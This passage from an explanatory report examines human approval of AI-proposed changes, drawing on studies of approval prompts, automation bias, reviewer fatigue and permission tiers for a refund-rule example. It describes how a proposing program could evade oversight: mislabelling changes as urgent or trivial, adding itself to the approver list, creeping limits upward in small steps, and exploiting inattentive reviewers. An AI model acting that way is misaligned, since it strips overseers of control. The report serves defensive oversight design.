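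AWS treats a timeout and a rejection as the same result. That is safe, but it loses information that matters if the proposer is a program that learns, because only a rejection is evidence of the proposal's quality. The refund shop keeps this information by recording *expired* and *rejected* as separate states. The separate states also expose a manager who blocks proposals by ignoring them. This is a weakness of no action by default, since such a manager never has to give a reason.

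Some products go ahead when nobody answers. HiveMQ's software connects industrial machines and lets customers build agents that act on the machines' data. According to HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, a new agent doesn't ask for approval unless the customer turns approval on. In the "supervised" setting, the agent asks and then waits five minutes, unless the customer changes the limit. If nobody replies, the default is to go ahead as if a person had approved.

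HiveMQ recommends that setting for reversible actions such as adjusting an alarm threshold. For actions such as deleting records or writing to customers, it recommends a "controlled" setting that cancels the action if nobody replies. This division fits the balance of harm and benefit fairly well. But most meetings last longer than five minutes, so silence over that time is little evidence that anyone agreed.

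### Where silence counts as approval

The Apache Software Foundation hosts open-source software projects written by volunteers around the world. Its projects use *lazy consensus*, in which a developer announces a plan by email and goes ahead if nobody objects, usually after 72 hours. Apache Airavata's *Lazy Consensus* explains that this wait allows for time zones and other commitments. The rule exists because the volunteers are busy and requiring explicit agreement would stall routine work.

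The Apache Software Foundation also limits lazy consensus. A project that requires review before code is added cannot use it for code changes. A single qualified voter can block a code change by giving a technical reason. To release a finished package, at least three members of the project's management committee must vote in favour, with more votes for than against. Only explicit votes count, so even the person managing the release must cast a vote to be counted in favour. The foundation's *How Apache projects use consensus* describes a release as an important, binding decision that is hard to reverse. Unlike a change to shared code, a package can't be taken back once strangers have installed it.

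Diplomats use a similar device, the *silence procedure*. The chair of a meeting sends member states a draft with a deadline, and the text is adopted unless one objects in time. This works partly because governments employ people to read such drafts, and partly because negotiators have often settled the difficult points before the draft goes out.

Some laws treat silence as approval to protect people from officials who never reply. Under Article 13(4) of the European Union's *Directive 2006/123/EC* (2006), a business that needs an authority's permission to offer a service gets it automatically if the authority misses its deadline. The authority may extend the deadline once if the case is complex, but must tell the applicant before the original period ends. Member states may choose a different rule where an overriding public interest, including the legitimate interests of third parties, justifies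 it. Authorities must also acknowledge each application as quickly as possible. They can't later claim that an acknowledged application never arrived, which rules out one innocent explanation for silence.

The European Union takes the opposite approach to personal data. Recital 32 of its General Data Protection Regulation (2016) states that silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity do not count as consent. The services directive deals with silence from a public body that has a duty to answer and whose delay hurts the applicant, whereas a private person asked for their data owes the company nothing and would bear the harm if silence counted as consent.

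US drug law contains both rules. A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first file an application with the FDA. Under section 312.40 of the federal rules, reproduced in eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, the company may start the trial 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency orders a *clinical hold*, which stops the trial. FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic and Biologic Drug Product Regulations, Part 3* acknowledges that this gives reviewers little time and presents the hold procedures as a response.

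Selling a drug now requires express approval, but under an older rule an application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Clarke's *50 Years Ago* describes how this rule applied to thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad prescribed for morning sickness. An American company applied to sell it on 12 September 1960, according to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*. Without an objection, the application would have taken effect that November. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer, refused to approve it because there was too little evidence that the drug was safe, and she kept refusing despite heavy pressure from the company. By the autumn of 1961, health officials abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects.

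The veto worked only because one new employee read the file and refused to give way. It also blocked only sales, and the company had meanwhile distributed the drug to nearly 20,000 American patients. The FDA later identified 17 cases of birth defects in the country. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and gave the agency 180 days, or longer if needed for its review, to make an explicit decision.

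Requiring express approval also had a drawback. For two decades, people argued over whether the new law made Americans wait longer for medicines than patients elsewhere. The FDA says this debate faded after 1992, when drug companies began paying fees to support its reviews and the agency committed to review targets. Congress responded to the delays by funding faster reviews, and drugs still needed the FDA's express approval.

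### What separates the two groups

Reversibility explains the difference between an Apache code change and an Apache release, but not the drug trials, since nobody can undo an injury to a patient. The number of people exposed is part of the explanation for the trials. The first phase of testing usually involves 20 to 80 closely monitored people, whereas a drug on sale may reach millions.

More important, the trial must also comply with the federal rules on informed consent and ethics board review, so in an ordinary trial the patients and the board have already said yes. The FDA's silence is not enough for trials that use an exception to informed consent, because the eCFR text requires the FDA's written authorization in advance.

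Where silence counts as approval, the harm is usually small or reversible, or someone else has expressly agreed. The silent party is usually a known group whose job includes reading proposals. The $200 refund limit does poorly on these tests. Answering is part of the manager's job, but refunds can't be reversed once they are sent, and nobody apart from the manager and the head of fraud would have agreed to anything.

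A proposal to reorder the questions on the refund form is a much better candidate for a veto window, because the shop can restore the old order in minutes and no money leaves the business. A two-day window could work, as long as the shop caps the number of such changes and starts the window only when a named person confirms receipt. Objecting must also be easy, because many managers will let a change through if they have to write a replacement form to stop it.

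### When waiting does harm

For *Automation management strategies*, Olson and Sarter surveyed 206 airline pilots, who strongly preferred automation that acts only with their consent, most often citing control as the reason. When time pressure or workload was high, or the task was less critical, their preference shifted towards automation that acts unless they object. In the same survey, 78.2% said automation had surprised them at some point.

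A preference is not evidence of safety. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested separately how well pilots judge what they consent to. The survey does suggest that a shop should settle its emergency rules on a quiet day, because a manager under pressure may accept arrangements they would otherwise refuse. It also raises doubts about vetoes in a crisis, because many of the pilots said that overriding the automation was too easy, too difficult or both. Olson cites a study in which more than 75% of the problems pilots reported with overriding automation came from reprogramming it, and the rest from taking over by hand.

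An urgent security patch is a hard case for no action by default. Suppose a flaw in the shop's software becomes public at 5 p.m. on Friday, attackers start using it, and the manager returns at 9 a.m. on Monday. If each unpatched hour costs the shop an expected $500, the 64-hour wait costs an expected $32,000. If a faulty patch would cost $10,000, then by the same formula, installing it without an answer is the better choice unless the chance that it is faulty exceeds 76%. Premise 2 is reversed, and premise 3 no longer holds either, because the software that was safe on Friday morning has become unsafe.

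Expiring certificates are more predictable because browsers reject them after a stated date. A website's certificate is a file that lets browsers check the site's identity. If nobody approves the renewal, most customers can't reach the site, even though its settings haven't changed.

The third case is a live system that is already doing harm, where leaving a proposed repair unanswered lets the fault continue. In a sample configuration from HiveMQ's documentation, an agent asks permission to stop a production line because a measurement has failed quality checks. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the system cancels the request and the line keeps running. The sample correctly marks both approving and rejecting the stop as high risk, but it still treats rejection as the safe default.

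None of these cases requires treating silence as approval. The simplest alternative is to ask someone else. If the manager hasn't answered within an hour, the card goes to a deputy, and an hour later to whoever is on call. If three people each miss a fifth of urgent requests independently, all three miss the same one less than 1% of the time. Their misses are not independent, though, on a public holiday or when the fault has also taken down the phone system. A deputy who knows too little to judge the card may approve it because it is marked urgent. Waiting three hours for an answer is also too long during some attacks.

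When even an hour is too long to wait, the manager can approve some changes in advance. For example, a standing rule might let the release program install a patch without asking if the software's supplier has signed it, the supplier lists the flaw as under attack, and the patch passes the shop's tests. Renewing a website's certificate is an even better candidate, because the new file differs so little from the old one. Such rules are consistent with no action by default, since a person has expressly approved a narrow class of changes.

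This kind of authority fails in an emergency the manager didn't foresee. It also fails if the proposing program decides what counts as urgent, because the program could then make any change without approval by calling it a patch. Requiring a supplier's signature helps prevent this, but suppliers sometimes sign faulty patches. Installing a patch on a few machines first limits the damage, but leaves the other machines exposed in the meantime.

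An emergency override is less strict than always requiring approval. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* says that, by default, administrators can bypass a project's approval rules and force a release, though a team can switch this off. An override is still better than a timer that approves changes automatically, because someone has to decide to use it. But engineers may start using it whenever a reviewer is slow, so the shop should log each use and have another person review it the next working day.

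Stopping a system is usually safer than changing it, so stops and rollbacks often need no approval. The FDA's rules for clinical trials also make stopping easier than restarting. The agency can impose a hold by telephone, and it can end a trial immediately if it finds an immediate and substantial danger to health, with a hearing afterwards. A company that has fixed the problem may ask the FDA to lift the hold, and the agency must reply within 30 days. If it misses that deadline, the company still has to wait, although a new trial could begin after 30 days without a reply.

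The refund shop can copy this by letting any staff member, or the program that proposes changes, pause automatic payments immediately, and by requiring an approved card to resume them. Pausing makes honest customers wait for their money, and a faulty program could pause payments every morning. The shop can reduce these delays by limiting how long and how often the program may pause payments without a person involved.

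Some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, have no safe way to stop. Rollbacks can also do harm, because the older version may contain a flaw that the newer one fixed, or may be unable to read records that the newer one has written. The organization needs to test a rollback before the change goes live, and to require approval for any rollback that would bring back a known fault.

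## How often approvers catch a bad change

No action by default blocks only the proposals that nobody answers. If the approver accepts a harmful proposal, the change still goes live. The *detection rate* is the share of harmful proposals that the approver stops. In experiments published in 2026, it ranged from about 14% to 76%. An older experiment with pilots helps explain why it can be so low.

### What pilots missed

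In a 2001 experiment, Olson and Sarter had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. The automation proposed actions that required the pilots' consent, and each descent contained a different conflict that should have made them refuse or step in.

Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, distinguish two kinds of conflict. A *goal conflict* is a problem with the instruction itself, for example when it breaks a flight rule or is impossible to follow. An *implementation conflict* arises when the automation does more or less than the pilot expects, or carries out the task in an unwanted way. In the refund shop, a rule to accept claims for 60 days would be a goal conflict if company policy allows only 30, while the lost fraud check is an implementation conflict.

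The pilots often failed to notice the conflict and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They were particularly bad at noticing implementation conflicts, and most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected. The $200 proposal has this kind of flaw.

Olson and Sarter attribute the misses to poor feedback from the automation and the pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do. Olson adds that pilots of highly automated aircraft tend to check particular instruments for signs that the system is doing what they expect, rather than scanning all of them. A pilot who does this will probably notice if an expected action doesn't happen, but has no reason to look for extra actions.

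Olson describes a simulator study in which nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the flight computer page that would have revealed an error still missed it, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. A decision card that lists the fraud check as the fourteenth of 20 side effects would have the same fault.

Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on their aircraft type were less likely to notice the automation's mistakes than those with fewer or more hours. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training and had not yet flown enough to make up for it. If that is right, a manager who has done the job for a year may be a worse approver than one who has just finished training.

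Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, also links poor detection to high trust in air traffic control and, surprisingly, to low trust in automation. Perhaps the pilots who distrusted the automation also understood it less. Whatever the reason, telling a manager to be more suspicious of the proposing program may not help much.

### A dangerous command in the middle of a session

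The largest recent test, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), is much closer to the approval prompts that people now see at work. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the experiment measured.

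Anthropic compared the approvers' answers with those of its classifier, a program that decides whether a command may run. The company published the totals and the counts for the two kinds of disagreement, so the counts for the two kinds of agreement can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
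| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

If each command had needed approval from both the person and the classifier, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, just over half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. People blocked 14.6% of the commands that the classifier also blocked, but only 5.2% of the ones it missed, where a second check would have mattered most.

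Testers also blocked dangerous commands less often later in a session, about 17% of them early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

The headline comparison calls for caution, partly because Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The comparison also leaves out how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked. Because it covers only dangerous commands, a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

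Some testers may have approved the command because they weren't working on their own code and it couldn't damage anything they cared about. But people who know someone is evaluating them may take more care than usual. It is hard to tell which effect was stronger.

Approving a command is also very different from approving a lasting change to a rule. The testers saw a line of text in the middle of another task, whereas the refund manager has a full card and several days to review it. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure, and a rule that pays out money is more like those changes than a routine command. The 13.6% is good evidence that people are poor at checking commands one by one, but it is probably too low for the refund shop.

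### What approval rates in daily use can prove

Anthropic's data from everyday use support the same conclusion, but more weakly. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and the company takes this as a sign that many of them click without reading. The approval rate alone doesn't show this, because careful users would also approve nearly all prompts if nearly all the proposed actions were sound.

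Suppose a manager approves 970 of 1,000 proposals. If 10 are harmful, the 30 rejections could include all 10. If 50 are harmful, the manager has caught at most 30 of them, or 60%, and may have caught none. So the approval rate can set an upper limit on the detection rate, but only if the share of harmful proposals is already known.

By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Many of those rejections must be about preference rather than harm, so 39% is not a detection rate either, but it suggests that people give a plan more thought than a command. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, found a similar split in a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% also said they often approve at least one type of action without a close look.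 These habits are self-reported, but a proposed refund rule is more like code or a plan than a command, so the manager may well give it more attention.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. A model graded how serious any harm was. Serious harm from actions the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier.

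This result covers only flagged sessions, however, and it depends on how often the system flags each kind. Suppose it flags 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and 3 in 1,000 automatic ones. Serious harm would then occur in at least 63 of every million manual sessions and 72 of every million automatic ones, the reverse of the order among flagged sessions. Users also choose their own mode, and those who choose manual approval may do so because their work is riskier.

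### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Two separate mechanisms can lead people to approve bad requests. One is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests even when it is wrong. It comes from trust in the system, so it can affect even the first request. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car crash into an object, presumably because they expected it to brake.

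*Approval fatigue* is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many similar requests. It depends more on the number of requests than on their source, so it could also affect someone who signs 200 expense claims from human colleagues in an afternoon.

Anthropic's figures suggest, as a rough estimate, that fatigue within the session accounts for only about 36 of the 910 misses, or 4%, so shorter sessions alone would not have fixed the problem. Even early in a session, people missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. At that rate throughout, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143. The remaining misses can't all be attributed to automation bias, because some testers may not have understood the command, and others may have brought a habit of clicking "approve" from earlier work.

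Fatigue can also lead people to stop answering prompts altogether. In 80 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, automatic approval was part of the cause. Some users had switched it on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A program that reduces checks after 50 approvals in a row could therefore do so just when the person has stopped paying attention.

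Attackers may try to wear reviewers down on purpose, or exploit automation bias with harmless-looking summaries, according to Google DeepMind work cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

Fatigue and automation bias need different remedies. Breaks and fewer requests can reduce fatigue, but they do little for a person who trusts the program too much from the start. A manager who gets 20 cards a week and reads four a day is probably more at risk from automation bias than from fatigue. If the same manager saves all 20 for Friday afternoon, fatigue becomes a concern too.

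### When fewer prompts did not help

An experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) suggests that cutting the number of prompts can even backfire. In the experiment, 113 people without a professional software background supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused each action separately. Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

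The standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11. The people who set the rules approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were prompted about, compared with 40.3% in the group that judged every action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions themselves. Perhaps they felt that some of the checking was already done. But the groups differed in several ways, so the cause isn't clear from this experiment.

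A third group relied on a model to review each action. Yan's figures imply that this blocked about 54% of the overreaching actions, compared with about 60% for people who judged each one. That gap could easily be due to chance, but the results differ greatly from Anthropic's 89% against 13.6%.

Part of the explanation may be that the two experiments tested different kinds of judgment. People often know better than a program what they asked for, but many can't tell what a line of shell code will do. The refund manager's task involves both kinds. The manager should be able to judge well whether the shop wants to pay $200 to someone with two past orders, but needs the card to tell whether the change also disables the fraud check.

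### How much the display matters

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people get more of the relevant facts. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 actions that an AI agent proposed, half of them harmful. In one example, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, but the agent has already copied the raw invoice data into that file.

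Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the person saw | Harmful requests stopped | Sound requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one place | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

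Most of the improvement came from extra facts. The last display only connected facts already shown, with a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Compared with the previous display, it reduced harmful approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the violation depended on a link across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with each of these two displays.

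The result supports using a full decision card, though the exact percentages may not apply in other settings. The volunteers were unpaid, and Hossain and colleagues had not registered their analysis plan in advance. More important, half of the requests were harmful, far more than normal, which gave the volunteers good reason to stay alert.

Across the three experiments, people caught a smaller share of bad requests when those requests were rarer. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, half of the requests were harmful, and people stopped 45% to 76% of the harmful ones. In Yan's experiment, 7 of 18 actions were overreaching, and people who judged each action stopped about 60% of those 7. Anthropic's testers each saw one dangerous command in a whole session and stopped 13.6% of these commands. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that rarity is the cause. But a refund manager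 who sees one harmful card in 20 will probably catch fewer than 76% of the harmful ones, even if the cards are good.

Knowing that an AI wrote a change doesn't seem to be enough to make people review it more closely. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked code reviewers how willing they would be to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed automated tests. For changes meant to improve performance, 23.0% were willing if a person had written the change and 12.1% if an AI had. The gap was larger for *refactors*, which reorganise code without changing what it does: 146 respondents rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher.

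Those answers measure how wary reviewers say they are, not what they catch. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used eye tracking on people reviewing short Python files with planted faults. Labels attributed some passages to a fictional AI tool. Reviewers spent more time on the labelled code but did not scrutinise it more. For the refund shop, a note on the card that a program wrote the rule is unlikely to help as much as a line about the fraud check.

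### Stating a reason before approving

Better facts help only if the approver thinks about them. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising AI agents gradually weakens the skills and attention it requires. One of their remedies is *pre-commitment*, where people record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. They also suggest asking a short question at high-stakes moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?"

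To use pre-commitment, the refund shop could first show the manager the current rule and the complaint that customers wait two days. The manager might write, "Put these claims at the front of the queue and keep the fraud check." If the shop then showed the $200 proposal, the manager would be more likely to notice that it drops the check. An honest answer to the question about assumptions could also reveal that the proposal assumes customers will go on claiming as they did when staff checked every claim, which nobody has tested.

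The idea is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues did not test it. Their position paper draws on earlier research, including work on interfaces that make people think before they accept advice. They acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike such interfaces, even when the interfaces reduce overreliance.

Writing reasons would also take the manager 40 minutes a week, at two minutes a card. That is reasonable for rule changes but impractical for someone who answers hundreds of prompts a day. People can also learn to type "looks fine" as automatically as they click "approve". And writing a reason doesn't help an approver who is missing a fact. A manager who doesn't know that the fraud check depends on the $50 limit can give a sincere and sensible reason for raising the limit.

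The shop could check whether the remedy works by adding *planted tests* to the queue. These are proposals it knows are bad and blocks from taking effect. Anthropic's altered prompts worked in much the same way. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting errors, and giving people who miss them a break, a different task or retraining.

But a single shop would learn slowly. Suppose writing reasons raises the detection rate from 60% to 75%. To have an 80% chance of confirming that difference at the 5% significance level, the shop would need about 150 planted bad changes reviewed with written reasons and another 150 without. At one a week, that would take nearly six years. A large company with many approvers could do it in a few months, but none seems to have published such a test.

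Review time is easier to measure. If the manager spends less time on each card while the approval rate stays the same, they may be paying less attention. Mitchell and colleagues warn that tracking review time is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge performance instead. Review time is also easy to fake, since anyone can leave a card open without reading it.

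### How many harmful changes get through

The detection rate matters because of what it lets through. If the manager answers every card and the shop promotes everything that the manager approves, then:

**harmful changes promoted = proposals × harmful share × (1 − detection rate)**

The table applies detection rates from the experiments to the refund shop's one harmful proposal a week.

| Detection rate | Where the rate comes from | Harmful changes a week | Harmful changes a year |
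|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Testers after 50 or more prompts (Anthropic) | 0.95 | 49 |
| 13.6% | All testers (Anthropic) | 0.86 | 45 |
| 45.0% | People with a short description (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.55 | 29 |
| 59.7% | People who judged each action (Yan) | 0.40 | 21 |
| 75.8% | People with the combined effect stated (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.24 | 13 |
| 90% | An assumed, very good approver | 0.10 | 5 |

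At a catch rate of 13.6%, the manager prevents only about seven of the year's 52 harmful changes. The manager may not realise this, because someone who approves every card unread is still right 19 times out of 20.

A small improvement in the catch rate matters more when the rate is already high. Going from 90% to 95% halves the number of harmful changes that get through. The same five-point gain from 13.6% reduces that number by only about 6%.

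Stricter review also blocks some good changes. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people using the best display stopped more harmful requests than people using the plain one, but they also approved fewer good ones. If those rates held in the refund shop, approvers using the best display would stop 16 more harmful changes a year and block about 58 more good ones. With a benefit of $200 for each good change, as in the earlier example, the best display would save more money than it loses if the average harmful change costs more than about $720. That threshold is probably too high, because the program can correct and refile a good proposal, but the shop can't always recover money it has paid out.

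The factors in the formula also affect one another. Suppose the proposing program doubles its output to 40 cards a week and the manager, now in a hurry, catches 40% of harmful proposals instead of 60%. The number of harmful changes that get through then triples, from 0.4 to 1.2 a week.

The shop can also use automated tests to remove harmful proposals before they reach the manager. At a detection rate of 13.6%, tests that removed half of the harmful proposals would cut the number the manager approves from 0.86 to 0.43 a week. Without the tests, the manager would have to catch 57% of harmful proposals to get the same result. But tests tend to remove the obvious mistakes, and the manager would probably do worse on the ones that remain, as Anthropic's testers did on the commands that the classifier missed.

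## Which changes should reach a person

Tests can remove harmful proposals before the manager sees them, but they hardly shorten the queue, because 19 of every 20 proposals are sound. At ten minutes a card, reviewing 20 proposals a week takes 3 hours 20 minutes. If the proposing program starts filing 200 a week, reviewing them at the same pace takes more than 33 hours, which is most of a working week. The shop then has to find more approvers, spend less time on each card or let some changes go live without a card.

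### What one company did when its queue tripled

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of doubling their output with AI within a year. The measure was the number of *pull requests* (proposed code changes that colleagues can review) merged into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The volume grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as much to review.

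| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A comment written by a reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

On these figures, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to do a fixed amount of careful reading and handle the extra pull requests by just clicking approve.

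The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones did not rise, so the lost reviews may not have been catching many problems. But He et al. warn that this measure misses defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. It would also miss a refund rule that loses money without anyone noticing, since people don't undo a change they believe is working. The study covered one company with no cap on its AI spending, so other companies may see better or worse results.

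### A model of a tiring reviewer

If careful reading is limited, showing a person more changes can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works through a model of this. A guard program scores each action for risk and sends those above a threshold to a reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews reaches a capacity *C*. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review, down to a floor of 20%:

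**reliability = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − *C*)**

Turan ran the model on 125 actions that a coding agent might take, mostly chosen because they are hard to judge.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
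| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending everything to reviewers is worse at each capacity, but that follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. Turan simulated the reviewers rather than studying people. The formula also has no term for rest, so it fits a manager who reads the whole week's cards on Friday better than one who reads four a day.

By the formula, a manager with a capacity of 20 who read all 200 of the refund shop's cards in one sitting would stop about 36% of the harmful ones, or 3.6 out of ten. If a program picked out 20 cards and the manager read only those, the shop would do better once the 20 included at least four of the ten harmful proposals. A random 20 would include one on average, so the program would have to do about four times better than chance. This can be hard. To let no dangerous action through, Turan's own guard had to send the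 reviewer nearly all the safe ones too.

One reason is that "risky" has no agreed meaning. Turan had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, and label each action as safe, needing approval or blocked. Their agreement, measured by *Fleiss' kappa*, was 0.52, about halfway between the agreement expected by chance (0) and perfect agreement (1). If chance alone made two reviewers agree 35% of the time, a kappa of 0.52 would mean they agreed about 69% of the time.

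The pragmatic reviewer rated 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. This difference suggests that a shop should write down how much risk it accepts, because the instruction "flag risky changes" doesn't give a guard a threshold. A model played all three reviewers, so the results can't show how often people would agree.

### Forbid, allow, and ask about the rest

So far, every change to the refund shop's live rules has needed its own card. With 200 proposals a week, the release program could sort them in this order:

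1. **Forbid.** If a change touches the approval gate, the list of approvers, the logs or the sorting rules, the program refuses it. A person who wants such a change makes it by hand, with a second approver.
2. **Allow.** If a change belongs to a class that the permitted approvers have accepted in advance, and stays within its limits, the program installs it and logs it.
3. **Ask.** Any other change gets a card.

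The system checks the forbidden list first so that a carelessly broad "allow" rule can't permit a forbidden change. Asking a person comes last so that changes nobody foresaw still get human review. Anthropic's Claude Code has a similar first step. To run an action on its "hard deny" list, a user must run it personally or leave the automatic mode.

To help decide which classes to allow, the shop can ask whether it can undo the change and its effects, how many customers or other rules the change reaches, how much the shop could lose from it, and whether the shop has made this kind of change before. The last question matters because past cases are a poor guide to a new kind of change. *Implementing technology change*, a review by the UK regulator the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reports that financial firms rated projects as high risk when they used technology new to the firm.

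| Proposed change | Can the shop undo it? | Reach | Value at stake | New? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a misspelled word in the refund email | Yes, for later emails | Everyone who gets a refund | Almost none | No | Allow |
| Raise the automatic limit from $50 to $52 | The rule, but not the refunds | About five claims a week | About $250 a week | No | Allow, up to a cumulative limit |
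| Raise the limit to $200 for repeat customers | The rule, but not the refunds | About 30 customers a week | $3,600 a week, or $20,000 in a bad month | Yes | Ask both approvers |
| Accept a photo of a damaged item instead of its return | The rule, but not the refunds | Anyone who reports damage | Unknown | Yes | Ask |
| Add the proposing program to the list of approvers | Only if someone notices | Every later change | No clear limit | Yes | Forbid |

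One very bad answer should be enough to send a change to a person. If the shop averaged the four answers into a score, a change that could lose $20,000 might still look safe because the other three answers were reassuring.

The release program must also work out the class of a change from its text, because the proposing program could label anything a spelling correction. For example, the release program could check that the old word is not in the dictionary and the new one is, so that replacing "now" with "not" would not pass as a correction.

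### Small changes that add up

The $2 increase seems too small to bother a manager with, but 75 of them, at three a week, would take the limit from $50 to $200 in 25 weeks. A card could show the manager the total change over recent months, but changes allowed without approval don't produce a card. The program could raise the limit this way without planning to, because if its developers reward it for shorter waiting times, each $2 step will count as an improvement.

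The remedy is a cap on the cumulative change, but the shop has to choose the starting point carefully. A cap of $5 a month still permits $60 a year, which would raise a $50 limit to $110. Measuring from the last figure a person approved is safer. If that figure is $50 and the cap is $5, the program can't raise the limit above $55 without approval, however much time passes, and only a new approval moves the starting point.

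Separate caps leave another gap, because changes that each stay within their own cap can still add up to a large increase in payouts. The program might raise the limit by $5, extend the claim deadline by two days and lower the number of past orders a customer needs. A shared budget closes most of this gap. The test program reruns the old claims with all the changes made without asking, and if these would have paid out more than $500 extra a week, the next change gets a card that lists them all. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the same idea for commands, with an automated reviewer that evaluates a chain of joined commands as one action.

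This kind of budget has drawbacks. The change that uses it up may be harmless, and the manager then has to reconstruct what the earlier changes did. Like any test on past claims, the estimate also misses shifts in customer behavior.

### Asking less often, and what it costs

The shop can also put several related changes on one card, which is called *bundling*. Ten to a card turns 200 proposals into 20 cards, but if each proposal has an independent one-in-20 chance of being harmful, about 40% of the cards will contain at least one harmful change. The manager must then either reject the whole card, including the sound changes, or let the harmful change through. Bundling also saves less time than the drop in cards suggests, because the manager still has to read all ten changes on each card. It works best for changes that make little sense apart, such as a new limit and the email that tells customers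 about it.

With *plan approval*, the manager agrees to a goal and a list of steps, and the program carries them out. This lets the manager question the goal before anyone has worked on the details, and people seem to read plans more critically than single commands. However, the manager approves the plan before the exact changes exist. Someone who agreed to "reduce waiting times for repeat customers" might find that the program removed the fraud check to do so. The plan therefore needs its own limits, such as "pay no claim above $50 automatically", and any step outside them needs a new card.

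The third method is to approve a class of routine changes once. IT managers call these *standard changes*, and the FCA defines them as pre-authorised changes that are low risk and relatively common and that follow a specified procedure. *Change Enablement*, an IT guide from Metro State university, adds that they need no new assessment each time. Some regulators also approve certain product changes in advance. The refund shop could treat correcting a misspelled word as a standard change.

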